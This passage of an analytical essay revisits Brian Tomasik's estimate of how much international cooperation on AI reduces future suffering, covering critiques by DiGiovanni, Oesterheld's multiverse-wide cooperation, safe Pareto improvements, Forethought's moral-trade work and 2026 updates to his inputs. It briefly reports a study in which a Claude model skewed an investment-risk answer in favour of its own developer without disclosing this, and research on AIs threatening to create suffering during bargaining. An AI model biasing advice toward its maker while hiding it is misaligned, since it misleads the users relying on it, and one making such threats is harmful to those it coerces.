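Because the estimate covers only one scenario, Tomasik lists seven more reasons for people who want to reduce suffering to support international cooperation. Some concern AI directly. Small "rogue" groups might build AI to serve peculiar ideologies that give less weight to suffering than most countries do, and stronger global governance could restrain them. He thinks even members of these groups might welcome such restraint, much as hockey players support a rule requiring helmets they wouldn't choose to wear. Cooperation should also slow or prevent an arms race, leaving more time for reflection before anyone makes irrevocable decisions about the galaxy.

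Other reasons concern the society that makes those decisions. When people fear violence less, they may admire kindness more than military victory. Tomasik also expects that protecting sentient software will require laws or norms on machine welfare, which are hard to imagine without stability and the rule of law. He also counts the nearly universal support for world peace as evidence from common sense. If suffering reducers help bring peace about, people with other values may return the favour.

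Tomasik thinks robustness is probably the strongest reason to promote cooperation. Most future suffering may come from something nobody can anticipate now, so it makes sense to leave our descendants with better institutions and values to deal with it. He gives the example of an altruist in 1800, who knew nothing of modern economics, game theory or computing and would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific problem, but could have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions would matter. On many concrete questions, an action is about as likely to harm as to help, so Tomasik sees robust projects as the best hope of doing something whose expected value isn't close to zero, and not merely as the cautious choice.

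The argument is less secure for negative utilitarians, since a wiser majority might still want to fill the cosmos with life and therefore with suffering. But Tomasik expects wiser people to have more sympathy for negative utilitarians' views, and to see the advantage of making concessions to them even if they don't share those views. He compares this to democracy, which is better in expectation than a random dictatorship even for those who lose the vote.

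### Whether anyone can know the direction

Anthony DiGiovanni, a writer on effective altruism, has since challenged this kind of reasoning. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we cannot compare the overall value of different strategies because we cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises. The first is that we can prefer one action to another for the good of everyone only if we have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. The second is that we have no such reason if we understand the consequences too coarsely. The third is that our understanding is that coarse when the consequences extend across the cosmos.

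By this argument, Tomasik has no good grounds for choosing 65% in his 2014 estimate. If anything from 45% to 65% is equally defensible, the result runs from −20,000 to 60,000, with no reason to pick a point in between. DiGiovanni also rejects arguments from past success, because whatever made a strategy work on a small scale may be a poor guide on a far larger one. This weakens the example of the altruist in 1800. Peace and good institutions helped people over two centuries through trade, politics and medicine, which is little evidence about how they would affect minds that a superintelligence might create. Those centuries also brought factory farming, a large exception for someone with Tomasik's concerns.

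Critics have attacked each of the premises. Some hold that our guesses about what does more good are better than chance, and point to the record of geopolitical forecasters. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence of such skill on a cosmic scale. Others note that we manage to make ordinary decisions even though they also have consequences nobody has thought of. He answers that we understand everyday matters far better and have a better record with them.

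*A case for ignoring unawareness* defends preferring simple, robust arguments. This would favour Tomasik's general case for cooperation, which takes a few sentences, over his chain of guesses. DiGiovanni objects that simple arguments are reliable only if the complicated effects they leave out are small or cancel out. Elias Schmied, a reader of DiGiovanni's 2026 post, remained sceptical that the possible harms of promoting wisdom and cooperation could outweigh the intuitive benefits. The harm he mentions is a commitment race, in which rivals hurry to bind themselves to demands before the others do.

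Another response, which *Bottom-Up Bracketing* credits to Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, is to set aside the beneficiaries for whom we cannot tell which option is better and decide based on the rest. This preserves some practical advice but offers little support for the 2014 estimate. If the effects on future minds are indeterminate, we ignore them, and the case for cooperation has to depend on preventing wars in the near term.

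DiGiovanni's argument applies to every far-future project, so it gives no reason to replace cooperation with a different far-future project. It is a stronger objection to the claim that far-future work of any kind is better than reducing suffering now.

### Where cooperation ranked

Tomasik placed cooperation somewhere in the middle of his priorities. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's arms-race essay, he had already guessed that promoting cooperation ranked below technical safety research like that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, he ranked MIRI's work above general efforts to make society more reflective, but doubted the gap was vast. According to *My donations past and present*, he endorsed donations to MIRI in 2014 while working for the Foundational Research Institute.

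He did rank cooperation above work on catastrophic risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) explains that preventing such disasters helps mainly by averting the wars and arms races that might follow. Promoting cooperation serves the same goal more directly, and cooperation on AI in particular had less funding.

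By July 2015 Tomasik was advising negative utilitarians to promote suffering-focused ethics and to research wild-animal and far-future suffering, without mentioning cooperation. His 2018 donation recommendations put the Foundational Research Institute first. In a 2022 note quoted in Grilo's *Brian Tomasik on charity* (2024), he names the Center for Reducing Suffering, closely followed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, as the best options for the long run. But he planned to give his own money to animal welfare charities, partly to avoid feeling that he was "wasting my life on excessive speculation".

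### If cooperation helps humanity survive

The July 2015 advice came in a note Tomasik added to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on catastrophic risks. The note withdrew the essay's support for reducing extinction risks other than AI. The essay had argued that even negative utilitarians might want to prevent catastrophes, because most disasters would leave survivors in a more hostile world, where they might later rush to build AI. But for someone who counts only suffering, complete extinction before space colonisation would prevent the suffering that colonisation might spread. Tomasik had come to think that some risks, such as malicious biotechnology, were too likely to kill everyone for the original argument to hold.

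A 2008 survey that Tomasik cites gave median estimates of a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic killing over a billion people and a 2% chance of one causing extinction, so roughly one in five such disasters would kill everyone. For natural pandemics the figures were 5% and 0.05%, or one in a hundred. Tomasik treated AI separately because he thought most AIs that wiped out humanity would still colonise space. In the essay, he also insists that nobody should support catastrophes, even if they turned out to reduce future suffering, because so many people care deeply about preventing them.

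The note also complicates the case for promoting cooperation. States that trust each other are less likely to fight a nuclear war or build biological weapons, so cooperation should make humanity more likely to survive and colonise space. The writer Simon Knutsson told Tomasik that survivors of a near-extinction, or another species that replaced us, would probably need to cooperate to get into space. Tomasik replied that authoritarian rule or fierce loyalty to one's own group might also hold such a civilisation together.

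This is less serious the more suffering cooperation prevents. In the 2014 calculation, a successful compromise cuts future suffering by 1 in 1,000. If the same cooperation raised the chance of colonisation from 50% to 50.05%, a negative utilitarian would gain nothing. But in the catastrophic-risks essay, Tomasik guesses that a future shaped by an AI race might be 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000% worse than a cautious, cooperative one. If the AI-race future were twice as bad, cooperation would have to double the chance of colonisation to cancel out the benefit.

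Tomasik had a partial answer in 2013. He thought it would probably be better, from a suffering-focused perspective, if humans never developed general AI, but he expected them to develop it whatever he did, so he tried to make the result more humane. This answer addresses how cooperation affects the way people build AI, but not how it affects their chances of surviving long enough to build it.

Tomasik accepted that some apparently shared gains can hurt suffering reducers. His example was education about disaster shelters, which would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. If ten people support shelters and one opposes them, the supporters have a net advantage of nine. If both groups grow a hundredfold, the advantage becomes 900, so the opponents are worse off even though their share has not changed. He hoped there weren't too many other exceptions. He last updated the cooperation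 essay in June 2016, without discussing whether cooperation might be one of them.

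## Later work on cooperation and the estimate's inputs in 2026

Almost nobody seems to have discussed the estimate itself. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum links to eight of Tomasik's essays on cooperation, including this one, and its only comment is an automatic summary from the forum's staff. The summary covers compromise, arms races and catastrophes but doesn't mention the calculation.

The general case for cooperation had more influence. Within two weeks of the calculation, Tomasik wrote another of the eight essays, *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*. It recommends helping groups with different values whenever this requires little sacrifice, unless they prove uncooperative. In 2017 the institute published a far more speculative argument for a similar attitude.

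### Cooperation with distant agents

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, starts with a game for 20 people who cannot communicate. Each can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or take $5. Taking the $5 pays better whatever the others do, but each person gets $38 (19 × $2) if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes. Oesterheld argues that people who know they think alike should give, because each person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

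If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things. We can never meet them, but we can do things they would value, and deciding to do so is evidence that they are doing the same for us.

Oesterheld estimates how much weight this should carry. Suppose $n$ agents always make the same choice. Each can produce $b_u$ units of value for itself, or $b_o$ units for each of $k$ agents picked at random. If all of them help others, any one agent has a $k/n$ chance of benefiting from each of the $n$ decisions, so it expects

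$$n \times \frac{k}{n} \times b_o = k\,b_o.$$

Helping others is better whenever $k\,b_o > b_u$. With $k = 1$, an agent should give up 10 units of what it wants if that produces 11 units of what a stranger wants. Oesterheld admits that the perfect symmetry is unrealistic. The calculation also gives a rule for choosing between actions, whereas Tomasik's gives an amount of suffering.

The paper also gives a reason to promote ordinary cooperation between rivals on Earth. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one cooperates, for totals of 4, 2 and 3. A bystander who cares about neither player would normally have no reason to get involved. But if both players' values are equally common elsewhere in the universe, a superrational bystander should try to raise the total by persuading either player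 to cooperate.

Oesterheld notes that this advice can backfire in games where one-sided cooperation is worse overall than mutual defection. For example, if the one-sided total were 1 instead of 3, persuading one player would lower the total by 1 if the other kept defecting and raise it by 2 if the other followed. The bystander would need at least a one-in-three chance that the second player would follow to avoid lowering the total on average. Tomasik's calculation includes a 35% chance of harm but doesn't model when harm occurs, and this example is one possible model.

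Oesterheld also advises against some of what Tomasik recommended to negative utilitarians in 2015: a person in a civilisation with average concern for suffering should not try to increase that concern at the expense of other values, because people elsewhere who care less about suffering would then probably do the opposite. The Center on Long-Term Risk still lists work on the idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, but its *Overview* says it "is not currently one of our research priorities".

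### From differing values to threats

In Tomasik's calculation, the worst outcome for someone who wants less suffering is that the less caring power wins, which leads to $1.02X$. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, covers much worse outcomes. An AI might threaten to create suffering it has no interest in because its opponent would give up a lot to prevent it, and it might carry out the threat if bargaining fails. In its preface to the agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

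Even a small probability of this would matter in Tomasik's model. Suppose carrying out a threat would add $X$ to future suffering, roughly doubling it. Compromise saves $0.001X$, so it would have no net benefit if it also raised the chance of the threat being carried out by 0.1 percentage points, and twice the benefit if it lowered the chance by the same amount.

Some readers of the agenda thought suffering could also arise on a vast scale without threats. One commenter wrote that an intergalactic civilisation might use 0.01% of its resources for nature simulations or very realistic video games that contain suffering. This is closer to what Tomasik pictured, though he assumed that only 0.001% of future experience would be negative. The commenter added that such suffering might be unusually easy to prevent, since a small group that strongly opposed it could win over a society that mildly disliked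 it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now works on harmful tendencies in AI systems as well as cooperation between them, according to its *About us* page. Its *Summer Update 2026* describes two lines of research, one on how language models acquire personas, especially malevolent ones, and one on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The institute hopes to persuade AI companies to keep these improvements possible. Neither line of research covers diplomacy between nations, the subject of Tomasik's estimate.

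In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If both do this before seeing the other's choice, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down. One remedy is to agree beforehand that they will simulate a war if bargaining fails, and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose the resource is worth 100, the odds are even and a real war would destroy 40. Each side would expect 30 from the real war but 50 from the simulated one, and neither would have to lower its demand.

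Simulating the war avoids a difficulty in Tomasik's account, where the rivals must agree on one of many possible deals. But the winner of the simulated war still takes everything. In his story of the ecologists and welfarists, where fighting destroys nothing, a simulated war would leave each side at 50, where it started. It prevents the losses from fighting, which his model leaves out, but provides none of the gain from blending values.

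Safe Pareto improvements may lead an AI to demand more because it expects failed bargaining to do little harm, much as an insured driver may take more risks. DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which joining the scheme would not lead the other side to raise its demands. Developers might also rule out some of these schemes by accident. For example, an AI could protect what it cares about by adopting a surrogate goal, which others would threaten instead. A strict ban on changing its values without human approval would prevent this if a war had left no humans to ask.

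### Moral trade after AI

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse return to the blending of values in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask how humanity could reach a future that achieves most of its potential value. They doubt that people will converge on the same ethics, even with superintelligent advisers, and think trade between moral views is the most likely route to such a future.

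For example, a majority with conventional values could build its utopia in the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to a minority of utilitarians. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. As with Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists, the deal works because the two sides care most about different things.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also agree with Tomasik that two groups gain little by compromising if each values every extra unit of resources as much as the last and wants very specific things, as with his paperclip and staple factions. They add that similar values can reduce the gains further. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The 2% difference in suffering between the futures of Tomasik's two superpowers is therefore little evidence of whether they could find a good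 deal.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic than Tomasik about enforcement. He worried that the winner of an AI race could break its promises, while they expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible. But the same technology could make threats more credible. In their example, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, hands over resources. Whether or not Bob complies, he is worse off than if Alice didn't exist. On views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

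Other things could prevent trade or spoil its results:

- If only a few people hold power, the best moral views may have nobody to bargain for them.
- A majority could ban things that it cares little about and a minority values highly.
- The timing of a deal could change its terms, because people who are easily satisfied now may want much more once they are rich.

The winner of Tomasik's race would be an extreme case of concentrated power. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future would have less than 1% of its potential value in expectation. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments in the essay.

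### When many people share a weak preference

Trade between two equally powerful parties can at most double what each of them gets. On Tomasik's scale, doubling would raise each party from 50 to 100, but the even deal on his curve reaches only about 62. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that can exceed this limit if enough people take part.

In a hypothetical case, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Without an agreement, everyone chooses the simulations. If they all agree to switch, each person gets a million galaxies of happy civilisations instead of one galaxy of their own simulations, which makes them a thousand times better off.

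With $N$ equal owners who value their private good $r$ times as much as the shared one, the gain is a factor of $N/r$. For two superpowers $N$ is 2, so they gain by switching to the shared good only if each values it more than half as much as its private one. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, but also favours a government that can tax people to pay for what they collectively value. In another example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate, and nothing if they don't. A dictator with the whole sum would also spend nothing on the shared good.

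This could be very good for suffering reducers. Forethought mentions that many people might want to end factory farming for moral reasons, and mild but widespread concern could achieve more than Tomasik's model of two competing powers allows. Oesterheld made a similar argument in 2017 but warned that some people care only about their private goals and would lose from such a shift.

But the shared good might not be one that Tomasik would want. Forethought worries that people might coordinate on excessive punishment, or on vast nature preserves, which it treats as having no value. For someone concerned about wild-animal suffering, the preserves could be very bad. Forethought also warns that coordination might make it easier to threaten a group with something all its members dislike. It still expects most people to benefit overall, but not necessarily those who care mainly about preventing bad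 outcomes.

Coordination is also difficult, since each person would prefer that everyone else pay. A contract that requires everybody's signature fails if one person refuses, while one that requires 90% tempts people to let others sign. The result also depends on people's preferences. If they always spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes, as many seem to do today, making those causes cheaper to support won't raise that share.

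### Updating the inputs

Tomasik's deliberately low 20% probability for strong AI looks far too low in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in May that there was a more than 60% chance AI could do fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily. This is one insider's forecast, and automated research is not quite the same as AI that can shape the long-run future. But someone who accepts it should probably give strong AI at least a 60% chance over the next few centuries, which would triple Tomasik's result to 180,000 suffering-years per person-year.

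An early arrival also gives other dangers less time to kill everyone first. Tomasik's 40% chance of surviving those dangers, spread evenly over 300 years, implies a yearly risk of about 0.3%. At that rate, humanity would have a 97% chance of surviving ten years. Replacing 40% with 97% raises the result again, to about 440,000.

The estimate for a race between nations is harder to update. In 2013 Tomasik saw a "decent chance" that governments would be the first to build general AI, but private companies now lead the field. X-Risk Daily (2026) reports that on 14 May Xi Jinping warned Donald Trump in Beijing that China and the United States could come into conflict over Taiwan. Such tension makes a national race more plausible, but not necessarily a race over values, which is what Tomasik's 10% covers.

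Companies may also influence an AI's values, even unintentionally. In *Value Leakage* (2026), listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Jan Betley, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues asked language models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, on behalf of someone considering an investment in an AI company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose that the company had affected its answer. This bias is far from permanent control of the future, but it suggests that an agreement between two governments might leave out some of the values that matter unless the governments also control what companies build.

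The table applies the changes in order, using illustrative guesses of 5% and 50% for the race.

| Input | Tomasik's value | New value | Suffering-years per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | – | – | 60,000 |
| Humanity develops strong AI | 20% | 60% | 180,000 |
| Humanity survives other dangers first | 40% | 97% | 440,000 |
| Nations race for their own values (low guess) | 10% | 5% | 220,000 |
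| Nations race for their own values (high guess) | 10% | 50% | 2.2 million |

Setting all three probabilities to 100% would give 7.5 million, or 125 times the original result. Even that increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the anthropic discount.

### A 200-year programme in ten years

The table leaves the effect of each person-year on the chance of compromise unchanged. If Tomasik's 50 million people have ten years instead of 200, they do 500 million person-years of work instead of 10 billion. By his linear rule, the chance of compromise then falls from 10% to 0.5%, but each person-year still adds $10^{-11}$.

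Time probably matters more than that, because extra workers can't speed up all progress toward cooperation. Moral tolerance may spread as one generation replaces another, and states need years to negotiate treaties and learn whether their rivals obey them.

Cotton-Barratt's model of problems with an unknown threshold gives a different answer. With the same 10% chance as before that compromise takes between 1 million and 10 billion person-years, the chance that 500 million is enough is

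$$0.1 \times \frac{\ln 500}{\ln 10{,}000} \approx 6.7\%.$$

The shorter programme would therefore keep about two thirds of its chance of success, but this assumes 50 million people, far more than anyone is likely to recruit. Ten thousand people would do 2 million person-years of work in 200 years, which might just be enough, but only 100,000 in ten years, which is below the minimum. In this version of the model, short timelines can reduce the value of an extra year of work to zero.

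### Whether rivals would agree

Some of the people building AI want governments to cooperate. Clark reproduces a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They say leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

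Such an agreement would give people more time to reflect and negotiate, which was one of Tomasik's other reasons for supporting cooperation. But it would not be a compromise in his sense, because two powers could both slow down and still intend to impose their own values on the future. The request is for tools that would make pacing possible, so it doesn't show that states can already verify each other's compliance.

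Tomasik's own numbers can be used to argue for racing. If the power that cares more about suffering could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, expected suffering would be

$$0.6X + 0.4 \times 1.02X = 1.008X,$$

slightly less than the $1.009X$ he expects from compromise. Someone who trusts one side's values and doubts that the other would keep a deal might therefore prefer to help the first side win.

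This works only if the rival doesn't speed up in response. If it does, the odds may return to 50%, and both sides will have taken more risks without gaining an advantage. The advantage is also tiny compared with the harm a race might do. If racing increases future suffering by 1%, the favoured side's 60% chance leads to about $1.018X$, which is worse than the original contest at even odds. Tomasik's guesses for this harm started at 10%.
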